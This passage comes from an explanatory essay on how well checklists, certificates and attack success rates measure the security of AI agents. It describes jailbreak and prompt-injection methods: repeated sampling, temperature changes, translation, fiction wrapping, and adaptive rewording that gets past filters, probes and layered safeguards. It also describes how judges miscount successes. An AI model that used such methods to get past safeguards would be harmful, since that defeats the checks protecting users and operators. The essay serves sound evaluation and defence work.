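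An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 careful firms, 1% of which make a claim for a cyberattack each year, and 1,000 careless firms, 5% of which do. Suppose also that a certificate has no effect on security, but 80% of the careful firms get one and 20% of the careless firms do.

| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
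| Certified | 800 | 200 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 1.8% |
| Uncertified | 200 | 800 | 2 + 40 = 42 | 4.2% |

Certified firms make 57% fewer claims because of a selection effect: safer firms are more likely to be certified. The certificate itself prevents no claims, but the insurer can still use it to set prices. If a government saw the 57% difference and made certification compulsory, all 2,000 firms would have certificates, the overall claim rate would still be 3%, and the insurer could no longer use certification to identify safer customers.

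A retailer choosing between AI agents is more like the insurer. It needs to know whether certified agents fail less often, but whether the certificate is the reason matters little. A regulator deciding whether to require the certificate needs to know whether certification itself reduces failures.

The English infection study suggests a way to detect selection. Installing software updates should reduce break-ins through known flaws but not how often employees lose laptops. If certified firms make far fewer break-in claims than uncertified firms but about as many lost-laptop claims, the controls are probably helping. If both kinds of claim are lower by a similar proportion, the certified firms are probably just more careful.

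Investigations of payment card breaches can make a checklist look more effective than it is, because investigators look harder after something has gone wrong. Businesses that handle cards have to meet a long list of security requirements, and investigators may check compliance after a breach. Even if they found an unmet requirement at every business that had a breach, they couldn't tell whether it had anything to do with the breach unless they inspected other businesses just as closely. Perhaps 95% of the businesses that had no breach would have failed as well.

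### No outcome study yet for AI checklists

No published study appears to link passing an AI checklist, or holding an AI certificate, to fewer incidents or a lower attack success rate. This is partly because the lists are new; ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is only about three years old. Sellers can't yet cite results to show that the certificates work, though the lack of studies isn't evidence that they fail.

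Comparing incident rates would be a slow way to test whether certified agents cause less harm than uncertified ones. If 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones had a serious incident each year, researchers would need to follow roughly 1,100 agents of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also depend on companies to report their own incidents.

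A stepped wedge trial with attack tests would be more practical. Suppose 40 sellers apply for a certificate and agree to start the process in random order. Every three months, one team attacks all 40 agents with new attacks, without knowing which agents have passed. If the success rate of the attacks falls faster among sellers that have started than among those waiting, the process is probably helping. If both groups improve at the same pace, as in England, the certificate adds little to what the sellers were doing anyway. The trial would also show whether the audit changes anything, because some sellers will meet the requirements only on paper.

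### Which AI controls suit a checklist

The catheter project had several advantages that an AI checklist may lack. Doctors knew how the bacteria got in, and each of the five practices either closed a route or reduced the time it stayed open. A colleague could watch the procedure and stop it, so a ticked step had probably been done. A hospital could also publish all five practices without making them less effective, because bacteria can't use knowledge of a checklist to evade it.

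These conditions distinguish between two of the controls the retailer might require for its customer-service agent. One is the £50 refund cap, which is a permission limit. The other is a prompt filter, a program that tries to recognise malicious instructions before the agent reads them.

| Condition | £50 refund cap | Prompt filter |
|---|---|---|
| Known cause of harm | Yes, the agent can request too large a refund | Only partly, because nobody can list every wording that will mislead the model |
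| Control directly blocks it | Yes, the payment system refuses the request | Sometimes, if the filter recognises the attack |
| An auditor can confirm it honestly | Yes, by requesting £51 | The auditor can confirm that the filter is on, but needs many attacks to learn how well it works |
| Works against an opponent | Yes, for refunds through that route | Less reliably, because attackers can reword their instructions until one gets through |

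A pass on the refund cap is therefore good evidence about the size of each refund. It isn't evidence of less harm overall, since a fraudster might ask for store credit instead or make many small claims. A pass on the filter gives the retailer much less information.

Other controls meet only some of the conditions. Keeping logs, for example, is easy to confirm but blocks nothing by itself. It reduces harm if somebody reads the logs in time to act.

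Human approval is the AI control most like the surgical checklist, and it has the same weakness. Suppose an employee has to approve every refund above £20. Even if the employee clicks "approve" 300 times a day without reading anything, the log will show an approval for each refund, just as Ontario's records showed a completed list for nearly every operation. The retailer could test the approval step by adding 50 obviously fraudulent requests over a month, with the payments blocked, and counting how many the employee rejects. Rejecting 45 would show that the step catches most obvious fraud. The agent would pass the same checklist item if the employee rejected only 5, even though the step would then provide almost no protection.

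## Whether an attack success rate measures safety

When the retailer plants 50 fraudulent refund requests, it knows which ones they are, so it can count how many its employee rejected. An attack success rate (ASR) is harder to interpret because somebody has to choose the goals, decide how many tries the attacker gets, and judge whether each reply counts as a success. Different choices can produce very different rates for the same model.

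### The rate and the quantity it estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use an imaginary drug trial to explain the problem. After three years, 65% of patients on a new drug are alive, compared with 40% on the old one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients. Each observed percentage is an estimate of the survival rate among all such patients, which statisticians call the estimand. For an attack success rate, the estimand is the underlying chance that an attack succeeds.

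To define that chance, a tester needs a threat model that specifies what counts as success, which population the attacker's goals come from, and what the attacker can do. For the retailer's agent, success might mean a payment that company policy forbids. The goals might be the frauds that customers attempted last year, and the attacker might get one conversation per goal through the public chat window.

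Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measure its intended quantity.

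The conditions matter much less to a tester who is only looking for weaknesses. One successful attack proves that the attack is possible, however the tester found it. The conditions become a problem when someone uses the rates to claim that one system is safer than another.

### One response against the best of 392

Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which introduced a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings and collected eight responses at each, for 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it succeeded.

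They compared this with an older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for 500 rounds to find a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. They collected one response per request for the older method. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the new method scored 0.89 and the old one 0.31, and they concluded that the new one was more effective.

The two success rates measure different things. If a request has a 1% chance of working each time, an attacker who makes 392 independent tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give the older method 392 tries, using strings from different rounds of its search. The new method might still do better, but the published figures don't show whether it would.

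They also repeated part of the experiment, collecting 49 responses to each request at every setting. The success rate on a single try stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to work on any one try, but it gave more requests a small chance of working where they had had almost none. Over 49 tries, a small chance makes at least one success likely. Most of the apparent effect of the settings therefore came from asking repeatedly.

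Junjie Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per request, and compared them with a baseline of one try at the unaltered request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline had a success rate of 0.31, the best method scored 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition alone by sending the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and reached 0.83. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little, but most of the jailbreak methods seem to have done worse than sending the unaltered request 50 times.

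One objection is that Chouldechova and colleagues set the temperature to 2.0, which is unusually high. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models. They sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. One judge counted at least one success for every request, and a stricter judge did so for half of them. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures don't measure how safe current models are. But a tester who gives one system more tries than another will make the same error with any model that sometimes complies.

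Unequal attempt budgets can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that keeps rewording the request with one that wraps it in layers of science fiction. When the rewording attack could collect up to 25 responses and the fiction attack only one, rewording won by 32 percentage points. When both could collect at most five, it lost by 50. (The researchers also reduced the number of separate searches the rewording attack ran, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.)

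### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Even with equal budgets, the measured rate depends on the judge. Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is a, the rate a tester should expect to measure is

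expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers beat equally often. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each system, but the kinds of mistake it makes differ between the two. The table includes the error rates that their figures imply.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
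| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

A buyer would conclude that System A is safer, although the only difference is how the judge reads the two systems' replies. This can easily happen in practice, because models refuse in different styles. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one model's unusual way of refusing for compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, the attack success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge, which reverses the order.

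False positives inflate the measured success rate most when the true rate is low. Suppose a tester makes 100,000 attacks on a system with a true success rate of 0.1%, using a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. There are 100 real successes, and the judge recognises 90 of them. It also counts about 999 of the 99,900 failures as successes. The measured rate is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate, and only about one in twelve reported successes is real.

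The assessor of the retailer's agent reported three successes in 1,000 attacks. A judge with an FPR of 1% would report about ten on average even if no attack succeeded, so the assessor's judge must have a much lower FPR. It could still miss successes, though. If it detects only half of them, the true rate is probably nearer 0.6%, which is over the retailer's limit of 0.5%.

Repeated attempts at a goal make a false positive more likely, because the judge could wrongly mark any of the responses as a success. With an FPR of 1% and 100 independent responses per goal, a model that never complied would appear to fail on 63% of goals. Best-of-N, for example, is an attack that can send up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), it appeared to be the strongest attack but came last after correction for false positives.

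### Same replies, different judge

Security teams often get their success rates from a scanner, a program that sends a model many kinds of attack and judges the replies automatically. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used scanner called Garak. They ran 25 categories of attack on three models and had two judges assess each of the about 23,000 replies. One was Garak's own judge, which mostly matches words and patterns, and the other was the language model Grok 4.1. Since both assessed the same replies, the tested models' behaviour couldn't explain any difference between their verdicts.

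The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In one category they disagreed on 97%. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain that, so the judges were probably applying nearly opposite definitions of success.

To find out which judge was more reliable, Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference. Across the 22 categories, Grok's verdicts matched the reference 89% of the time and Garak's 72%, though Garak's matched it more often in four categories. Changing the judge could move a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is the worst case, in which all the judge's mistakes shift the rate in the same direction, whereas some would normally cancel out.

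The reference can be wrong too. It agreed with a human on 93% of 200 replies, but the human was the paper's first author, and two language models may make the same mistakes. Errors in the reference could change the 72% and 89% figures, but not the finding that verdicts change with the judge.

Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to three models and translated the replies back into English. The success rate was 96.0% under a judge that counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% under a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. It is fairly clear that the first judge was wrong. When the researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, which does not help an attacker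 even though it contains no refusal.

No judge in the study was always the strictest. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave the science fiction attack a success rate of 0%, while the language model gave it 37%. Without human labels, nobody can tell which figure is more accurate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* did use human labels, for more than 6,000 replies. It tested four automated judges on a selection of these with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and their average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy across all replies would be higher, because people had labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right. But an attack success rate counts flagged replies, so mistakes about those replies matter most. Using a panel of judges doesn't solve the problem,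 since the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

These results are much less worrying for attacks on agents that can act. When Snyk checks whether an outside address received a secret file, it tests for an actual event, whereas most of Garak's rules look for patterns in a reply's text. The retailer can likewise count unauthorised refunds from its payment records. An ASR based on such records can have almost no judge error, but the retailer would still need a judge for harms done by words, such as a reply that reveals part of another customer's address.

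### Requests that break no policy, and harms of different sizes

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate is a poor measure of safety if many of the test's requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Unaltered, the requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, and up to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.

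They compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly wouldn't have, and the other seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign materials, without asking it to do so. On a lenient reading of the policy, a model that refused the one clear violation and answered the rest would have behaved perfectly, yet the test would have recorded a 90% attack success rate. Chu and colleagues had reported a rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban, but the requests don't support that conclusion. The 0.83 from repeated asking is also a doubtful measure of danger, because some of those successes were answers the policy allowed.

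Comparing categories is risky for a similar reason. If 40% of fraud requests and 10% of drug requests succeed, the model may be weaker on fraud, or the testers may have written easier fraud requests. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. Comparing the two rates would make sense if the testers had drawn both sets from real user requests, since the rates would then show how often the model misbehaves in practice.

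Testers also have to decide how fully a reply must answer a harmful request to count as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts replies that people labelled "partially successful" as successes. If 10 replies in 100 fully answer a harmful request and 20 partly answer it, this rule gives an ASR of 30%, while counting only full answers gives 10%. Both rules are defensible, but a buyer who doesn't know which rule a tester used could misjudge the system by a factor of three.

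The average also leaves out how much harm each success could do. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets attackers do than their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers could find it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

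Suppose "several" means five. A level 4 jailbreak is then 125 times as serious as a level 1 jailbreak. If testers find ten level 1 jailbreaks in one model and a single level 4 jailbreak in another, the second model would look safer by ASR, even though the total severity of its jailbreaks is more than twelve times as high.

A jailbreak's severity can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score zero, because every scanner finds Log4Shell.

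### Correcting the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues don't recommend abandoning ASRs, but they ask testers to define what they are measuring, compare only quantities that match, check that the goals violate the stated rules, and report the judge's error rates separately for each system and attack method. Nguyen and colleagues add that testers should allow the same number of responses on both sides of a comparison and report how failures accumulate over repeated tries.

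Some testers already report the attacker's effort. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, gives the cost of developing an attack that extracts harmful information across every subject tested. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $58. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no such attack and estimated that one would probably cost more than $14,000. A buyer can learn more from this cost than from a success rate with an unstated budget, though the cost still depends on the judge and on the testers' skill.

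If testers know a judge's error rates, they can work backwards to the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical screening, which for an ASR becomes

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for System B and (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for System A, which removes the false difference between them.

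Testers usually estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of the replies, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples can be enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That is useful when the rate is near 30%, but it doesn't help a retailer tell 0.3% from 0.5%. With a true rate of 0.1% and an FPR of about 1%, testers would need to know the FPR to within roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which would take about 38,000 labelled failures.

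When successes are rare, people can much more easily read every reply that the judge flags. In the example with 100,000 attacks, they would read 1,089 replies and find 90 real successes, for a rate of 0.09%. They would not see the ten successes that the judge missed, but the measured rate would be close to the true 0.1%. In a test of 1,000 attacks, they would read about 11 replies.

Testers also have to calculate the error rates separately for each system. Suppose they label replies only from System A and use its error rates to correct both results. System A correctly comes out at 0.5, but System B comes out at (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or about 0.73. The correction widens the false gap between them from 14 percentage points to 23.

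Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data on two models answering biology questions. One model was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that clearly excluded the true difference. With separate error rates, the estimated difference was almost zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Another method got the direction right but exaggerated the size. The judge assessed one of the models too poorly to give a reliable estimate. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim in such cases, which seems better than looking for a formula that gives a clear answer.

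### Pass-fail tests with the same judge

Defenders of checklists can't use these problems as an argument for replacing a success rate with a pass mark, because a pass-fail test with the same judge makes the same mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show that the pass mark has to move with the judge's error rates. If the retailer will tolerate a true rate of t, the matching limit on the judge's count is

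FPR + (TPR − FPR) × t.

With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 1% and a tolerance of 0.5%, the limit is about 1.4%. A retailer that kept the limit at 0.5% and ran 3,000 attacks would allow 15 successes, but the judge would report about 30 even for an agent that never failed, so that agent would almost certainly fail the test. If the judge instead missed half the real successes and made no false alarms, the same 0.5% limit would tend to pass agents with true rates of up to 1%. Feng and colleagues also make the limit stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge, so that an unsafe model rarely passes by luck.

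The same applies to a checklist item such as the draft OWASP requirement that guardrails prevent disallowed content. An auditor who tests it has to judge whether each reply is disallowed, or rely on another judge to do so. A published ASR gives a buyer reason to ask how the tester counted successes, but if the audit report records only that the requirement was met, the buyer may not realise that anyone had to judge the replies.

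## Attackers who adapt to the defence

With an accurate judge, a buyer can learn how an agent did against the attacks in a test. But real fraudsters can use other attacks. They can see how the agent refuses, change their approach, try again, and keep using whatever works.

### The best attack somebody can find

Suppose the three successful attacks on the retailer's agent work every time and the other 997 never do. A fraudster who picks one of the 1,000 attacks at random has a 0.3% chance of success, but one who knows which three work will succeed every time.

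For accidents, the average is usually the right figure. A valve doesn't search for the conditions in which it will stick, so an engineer can estimate how often those conditions occur. Attackers do search for the conditions in which a system fails. What matters for security is therefore how often the best attack that an opponent can afford to find will succeed. If attack a works with probability p(a) and costs c(a) to find, then

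success rate at budget B = the largest p(a) among attacks with c(a) ≤ B.

The attacker's budget includes money, time and the number of tries. The attack success rate (ASR) on a static test set is the average of p(a), the probability that attack a succeeds, over a list of attacks written beforehand.

Nobody can list every possible attack, so testers can't calculate the largest p(a). The best attack they find gives only a lower bound on it, because a more skilled tester might find a better one. Testing can therefore prove that a defence is weak, but a failure to break it is little evidence that it is strong unless the testers were skilled and tried hard.

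### How a useless filter can pass

Suppose a seller trains a prompt filter on 1,000 published attacks, and it learns to stop 990 of them. An auditor correctly confirms that the filter is installed, and a tester who sends the same 1,000 attacks correctly measures an attack success rate of 1%.

A fraudster rewrites a message until one version gets past the filter. If each new version has an independent 5% chance of working, the fraudster has about a 95% chance of succeeding within 60 tries and can then reuse the version that worked. The measured rate was low because the seller had fitted the filter to the test, like a student who has seen the exam questions.

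The seller may not have meant to cheat, since published attacks are the obvious material for both training and testing. Developers also have good reason to block known attacks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks over 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak technique that led to the model's temporary withdrawal. That protects against people who copy the technique, but the figure is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks techniques developed to get around it.

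### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much difference an adaptive attacker makes. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

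The researchers kept each defence's original test where they could but replaced the attacks. They used four kinds of attack: calculations based on the model's internal workings, reinforcement learning, automated search, and attempts by more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to succeed.

Adaptive attacks broke most of the defences tested, with success rates above 90%. Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep a model focused on its user's request when it reads outside material. Spotlighting marks which text comes from where, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the outside material. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but an automated adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. Competition participants also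 found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

Judge error probably doesn't explain these results, because the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. They also noticed that the same types of attack worked whether or not a model had a defence that relied on added instructions. Those defences had lowered the static rate but did little to hinder adaptive attackers.

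However, the 95% figure doesn't predict what a retailer would experience. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much that would cost. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can defeat it in a day. That is a sensible standard for a bank that moves $200,000 at a time. A shop with a £50 refund cap might be satisfied with a defence that takes a day of computing to break, since few fraudsters would pay for that much computing to get £50.

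The researchers also tested each defence separately, whereas companies often combine several. The results are strong evidence against trusting a low static rate, but they don't show how well a combination would resist attack.

### Rates by product and number of tries

Some developers now publish separate rates for different products and attempt budgets. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In one restricted coding setting, none of 200 prompt injection attempts worked, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, by looking at the screen and clicking, the results were much worse:

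| Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |
| 200 attempts, with extra safeguards | 57.1% |

A salesperson could quote 0% and a critic 78.6%, both truthfully. The percentages at 200 attempts match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic used 14 scenarios in a later test of the same kind. If this test also had 14, the apparent benefit of the safeguards is a difference of three scenarios.

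Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports the later test. An attacker trained on the 14 scenarios made 200 tries in each. Only two of the 2,800 tries succeeded, each in a different scenario. Even if the two tests weren't identical, this looks like real progress in seven months.

Fable 5.1 also did well on a set of 1,804 prompt injections that the security company Gray Swan had collected from public competitions. An attacker's chance of success was 0.1% with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, it was 9.2% with 15 tries.

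Those competition attacks were written against other models, though. Anthropic says that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark, because participants tailor their attacks to the model they are attacking. It leaves those models out to keep the comparison fair, so none of the rates in the comparison measures how a model does against attacks designed for it.

### A better attacker with the same number of tries

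The coding tests in the same document show how much the attacker's preparation matters. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and gave it 200 tries at each. It then trained a stronger version for longer on more varied attacks, and gave it the same number of tries at the same scenarios. Anthropic ran the tests with and without probes, which inspect outside material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. The table shows the share of tries that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning.

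| Model | Earlier attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Earlier attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.42% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |

Without probes, the success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. A buyer would have preferred Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 based on the earlier results, but the later ones would have reversed that preference. With probes, Fable 5.1 moved from third place to first. Stating the number of attempts allowed is therefore not enough to make a success rate meaningful, because a well-prepared attacker can do far more with 200 tries than a poorly prepared one.

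The probes clearly helped, but the share of successful tries makes them look more effective than they were against a persistent attacker. With probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of its tries against Fable 5.1 but succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know exactly what the target agent is doing and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair point about someone who emails a stranger's agent, but it is weaker for a product anyone can buy, since an attacker can practise on a private copy and send only the attack that worked.

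The newest models also had an advantage because Gray Swan trained the earlier attacker against older Claude models and didn't retrain it for the new ones. An attacker trained on Fable 5.1 might have done better.

Anthropic's browser test gives the most reassuring figure but has the least adaptive attacker. None of the attacks on Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on worked in any of 110 scenarios, at ten tries each. But the testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. The result shows that the safeguards stop those attacks, but not what would happen if somebody spent a month studying the safeguards.

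### When one safeguard weakens or hides another

The tests of Fable 5.1 also revealed a problem that a list of separate controls would not show. When a request triggers a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This fallback is meant to limit the help a hacker can get. But in the coding test without probes, all the stronger attacker's successes came through answers from Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

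An auditor could have marked the filter, the fallback and the newer model's training as present and working. Together they still sent many prompt injections to a model that was easier to fool. (The 2,826 failures don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted every attack, because the filter may have diverted the most dangerous ones.)

Whether testers include the fallback can change the published rate considerably. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June document, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive coding attacks on Fable 5. Anthropic first counted fallback answers in September, and the rate was 9.70%. The fallback may not explain the whole difference, since the June rate for Opus 4.8 was only 2.09%. But buyers get the fallback too, so the September figure is more relevant.

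One safeguard can also hide a fault in another. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's latest flagship model on requests for help evading biological screening. Versions with all their production safeguards refused every time. But an early version rarely refused when the testers switched off the external filters. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without them.

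If SecureBio had tested only the complete product, it would have recorded a perfect result both before and after the repair, and missed a difference that would have mattered as soon as an attacker got past the filters. Testers who want to know how a layered defence will cope with adaptive attackers should therefore test the layers separately as well as together.

Multiplying the layers' failure rates is also risky. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and a check on the agent's actions misses 5%, the product is 0.25%, or one attack in 400. This calculation assumes that the two miss attacks independently, but an adaptive attacker looks for attacks that both miss and has to find only one to succeed.

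### An outside test of three models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared static and adaptive jailbreaks on the same models. Franco first tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, and added Fable 5.1 some months later. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the reply as harmful.

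The static attacks disguised each request in one of six fixed ways. They succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. In the strongest adaptive attack, another model revised the request in response to the target's replies. This attack succeeded for 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of those to Fable 5.

Those percentages exaggerate the advantage of adapting, because the adaptive attack could try several versions of a request before Franco counted one attempt, while each disguise counted as a separate attempt. Comparing the attacks by request is fairer. The static attacks produced 80 successes against Opus 4.8, so they worked for at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or about 1%. Against Fable 5, they worked for at most about 0.2% of requests. The adaptive attack was at least 8 times as effective against Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as effective against Fable 5.

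Most successes came within the first one or two revisions, and further revisions added little. A single attack method can soon stop producing new kinds of attack, so allowing 1,000 tries instead of 100 may barely change the result. Testers may learn more by using a different or better attacker, as Gray Swan's results also suggest.

One attack rephrased each request persuasively, once, without using the target's reply. It worked for 0.4% of requests to Fable 5 but 7.6% to Fable 5.1, close to the adaptive attack's 8.8%. An assessor who had seen the results for Fable 5 might have dropped the persuasive attack and missed this weakness in Fable 5.1. Some of the increase may be due to the newer model that Franco used to write the attacks on Fable 5.1.

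Fable 5 did best overall on the two attack methods that Franco used against all three models, and the newest model did worst. So results for one version are a poor guide to results for the next, even when both come from the same developer.

### Risk models when the opponent chooses

Adaptive attackers are also a problem for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that methods designed for engineered systems don't generally carry over to terrorism, because terrorists can research their options before choosing one.

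They add that better experts wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a bank knows that exactly one of its two entrances is unlocked but has no idea which. If a burglar picks an entrance at random, the bank is right to estimate a 50% chance that he gets in. But a burglar who tries the handles first will always get in. The bank's estimate is calibrated to the information it has, but the burglar acts on better information.

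Changing a defence can also change what attackers do. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month on a bank's agent, all through its chat window, where 2% succeed. They could attack by email instead, but only 1% of those attempts would work. The bank can afford either a strong filter for chat or a moderate one for both chat and email.

| Bank's choice | Success rate by chat | Success rate by email | Monthly successes if criminals stay with chat | Monthly successes if they use the weaker route |
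|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 2% | 1% | 20 | 20 |
| Strong chat filter | 0.2% | 1% | 2 | 10 |
| Moderate filter on both | 0.8% | 0.8% | 8 | 8 |

An analyst who assumes the number of attempts by each route is fixed would recommend the strong chat filter. If the criminals notice that email has become easier and switch to it, the moderate filters are better. A ranking of safeguards based on rough risk estimates can therefore be unaffected by large errors in the size of a loss and still be wrong because the analyst assumed that attackers would not change routes.

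Analysts can use game theory to include the attackers' choice. They work out the attackers' best response to each possible defence, then pick the defence that makes that response least attractive to the attackers. In the example, this means comparing the figures in the last column. The attackers' behaviour is then an output of the model rather than an input.

This answers part of the objection, but the analyst still needs to know what attackers want, what they can see and how much effort they will make. If only some of the criminals switch to email, the strong chat filter may be best after all. With a share s switching, it allows

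2 × (1 − s) + 10 × s

successes a month, which is below 8 as long as s is less than 75%. The bank is back to estimating a probability, though it is now asking the right question. It could also watch for the switch. If attacks by email start to rise after the chat filter goes in, the bank can move some of its spending.

Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that do reasonably well across a range of beliefs about the attacker. The bank might therefore accept the moderate filters, which allow 8 successes whatever the criminals do, while the strong filter allows from 2 to 10. But a bank with good evidence that its attackers are lazy could reasonably choose the strong filter.

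### What an impossibility result means for guardrails

Some experts think the search for a secure filter is hopeless. The security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote in August 2025 that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure" against prompt injection (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apostol Vassilev, a computer scientist at NIST, argues more formally in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every possible input.

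Vassilev builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that if a computer could list a consistent set of axioms, and those axioms are strong enough for arithmetic, they leave some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements as a new axiom still leaves other true statements unprovable. By analogy, a developer who adds a guardrail for each newly discovered attack will always have more attacks to discover.

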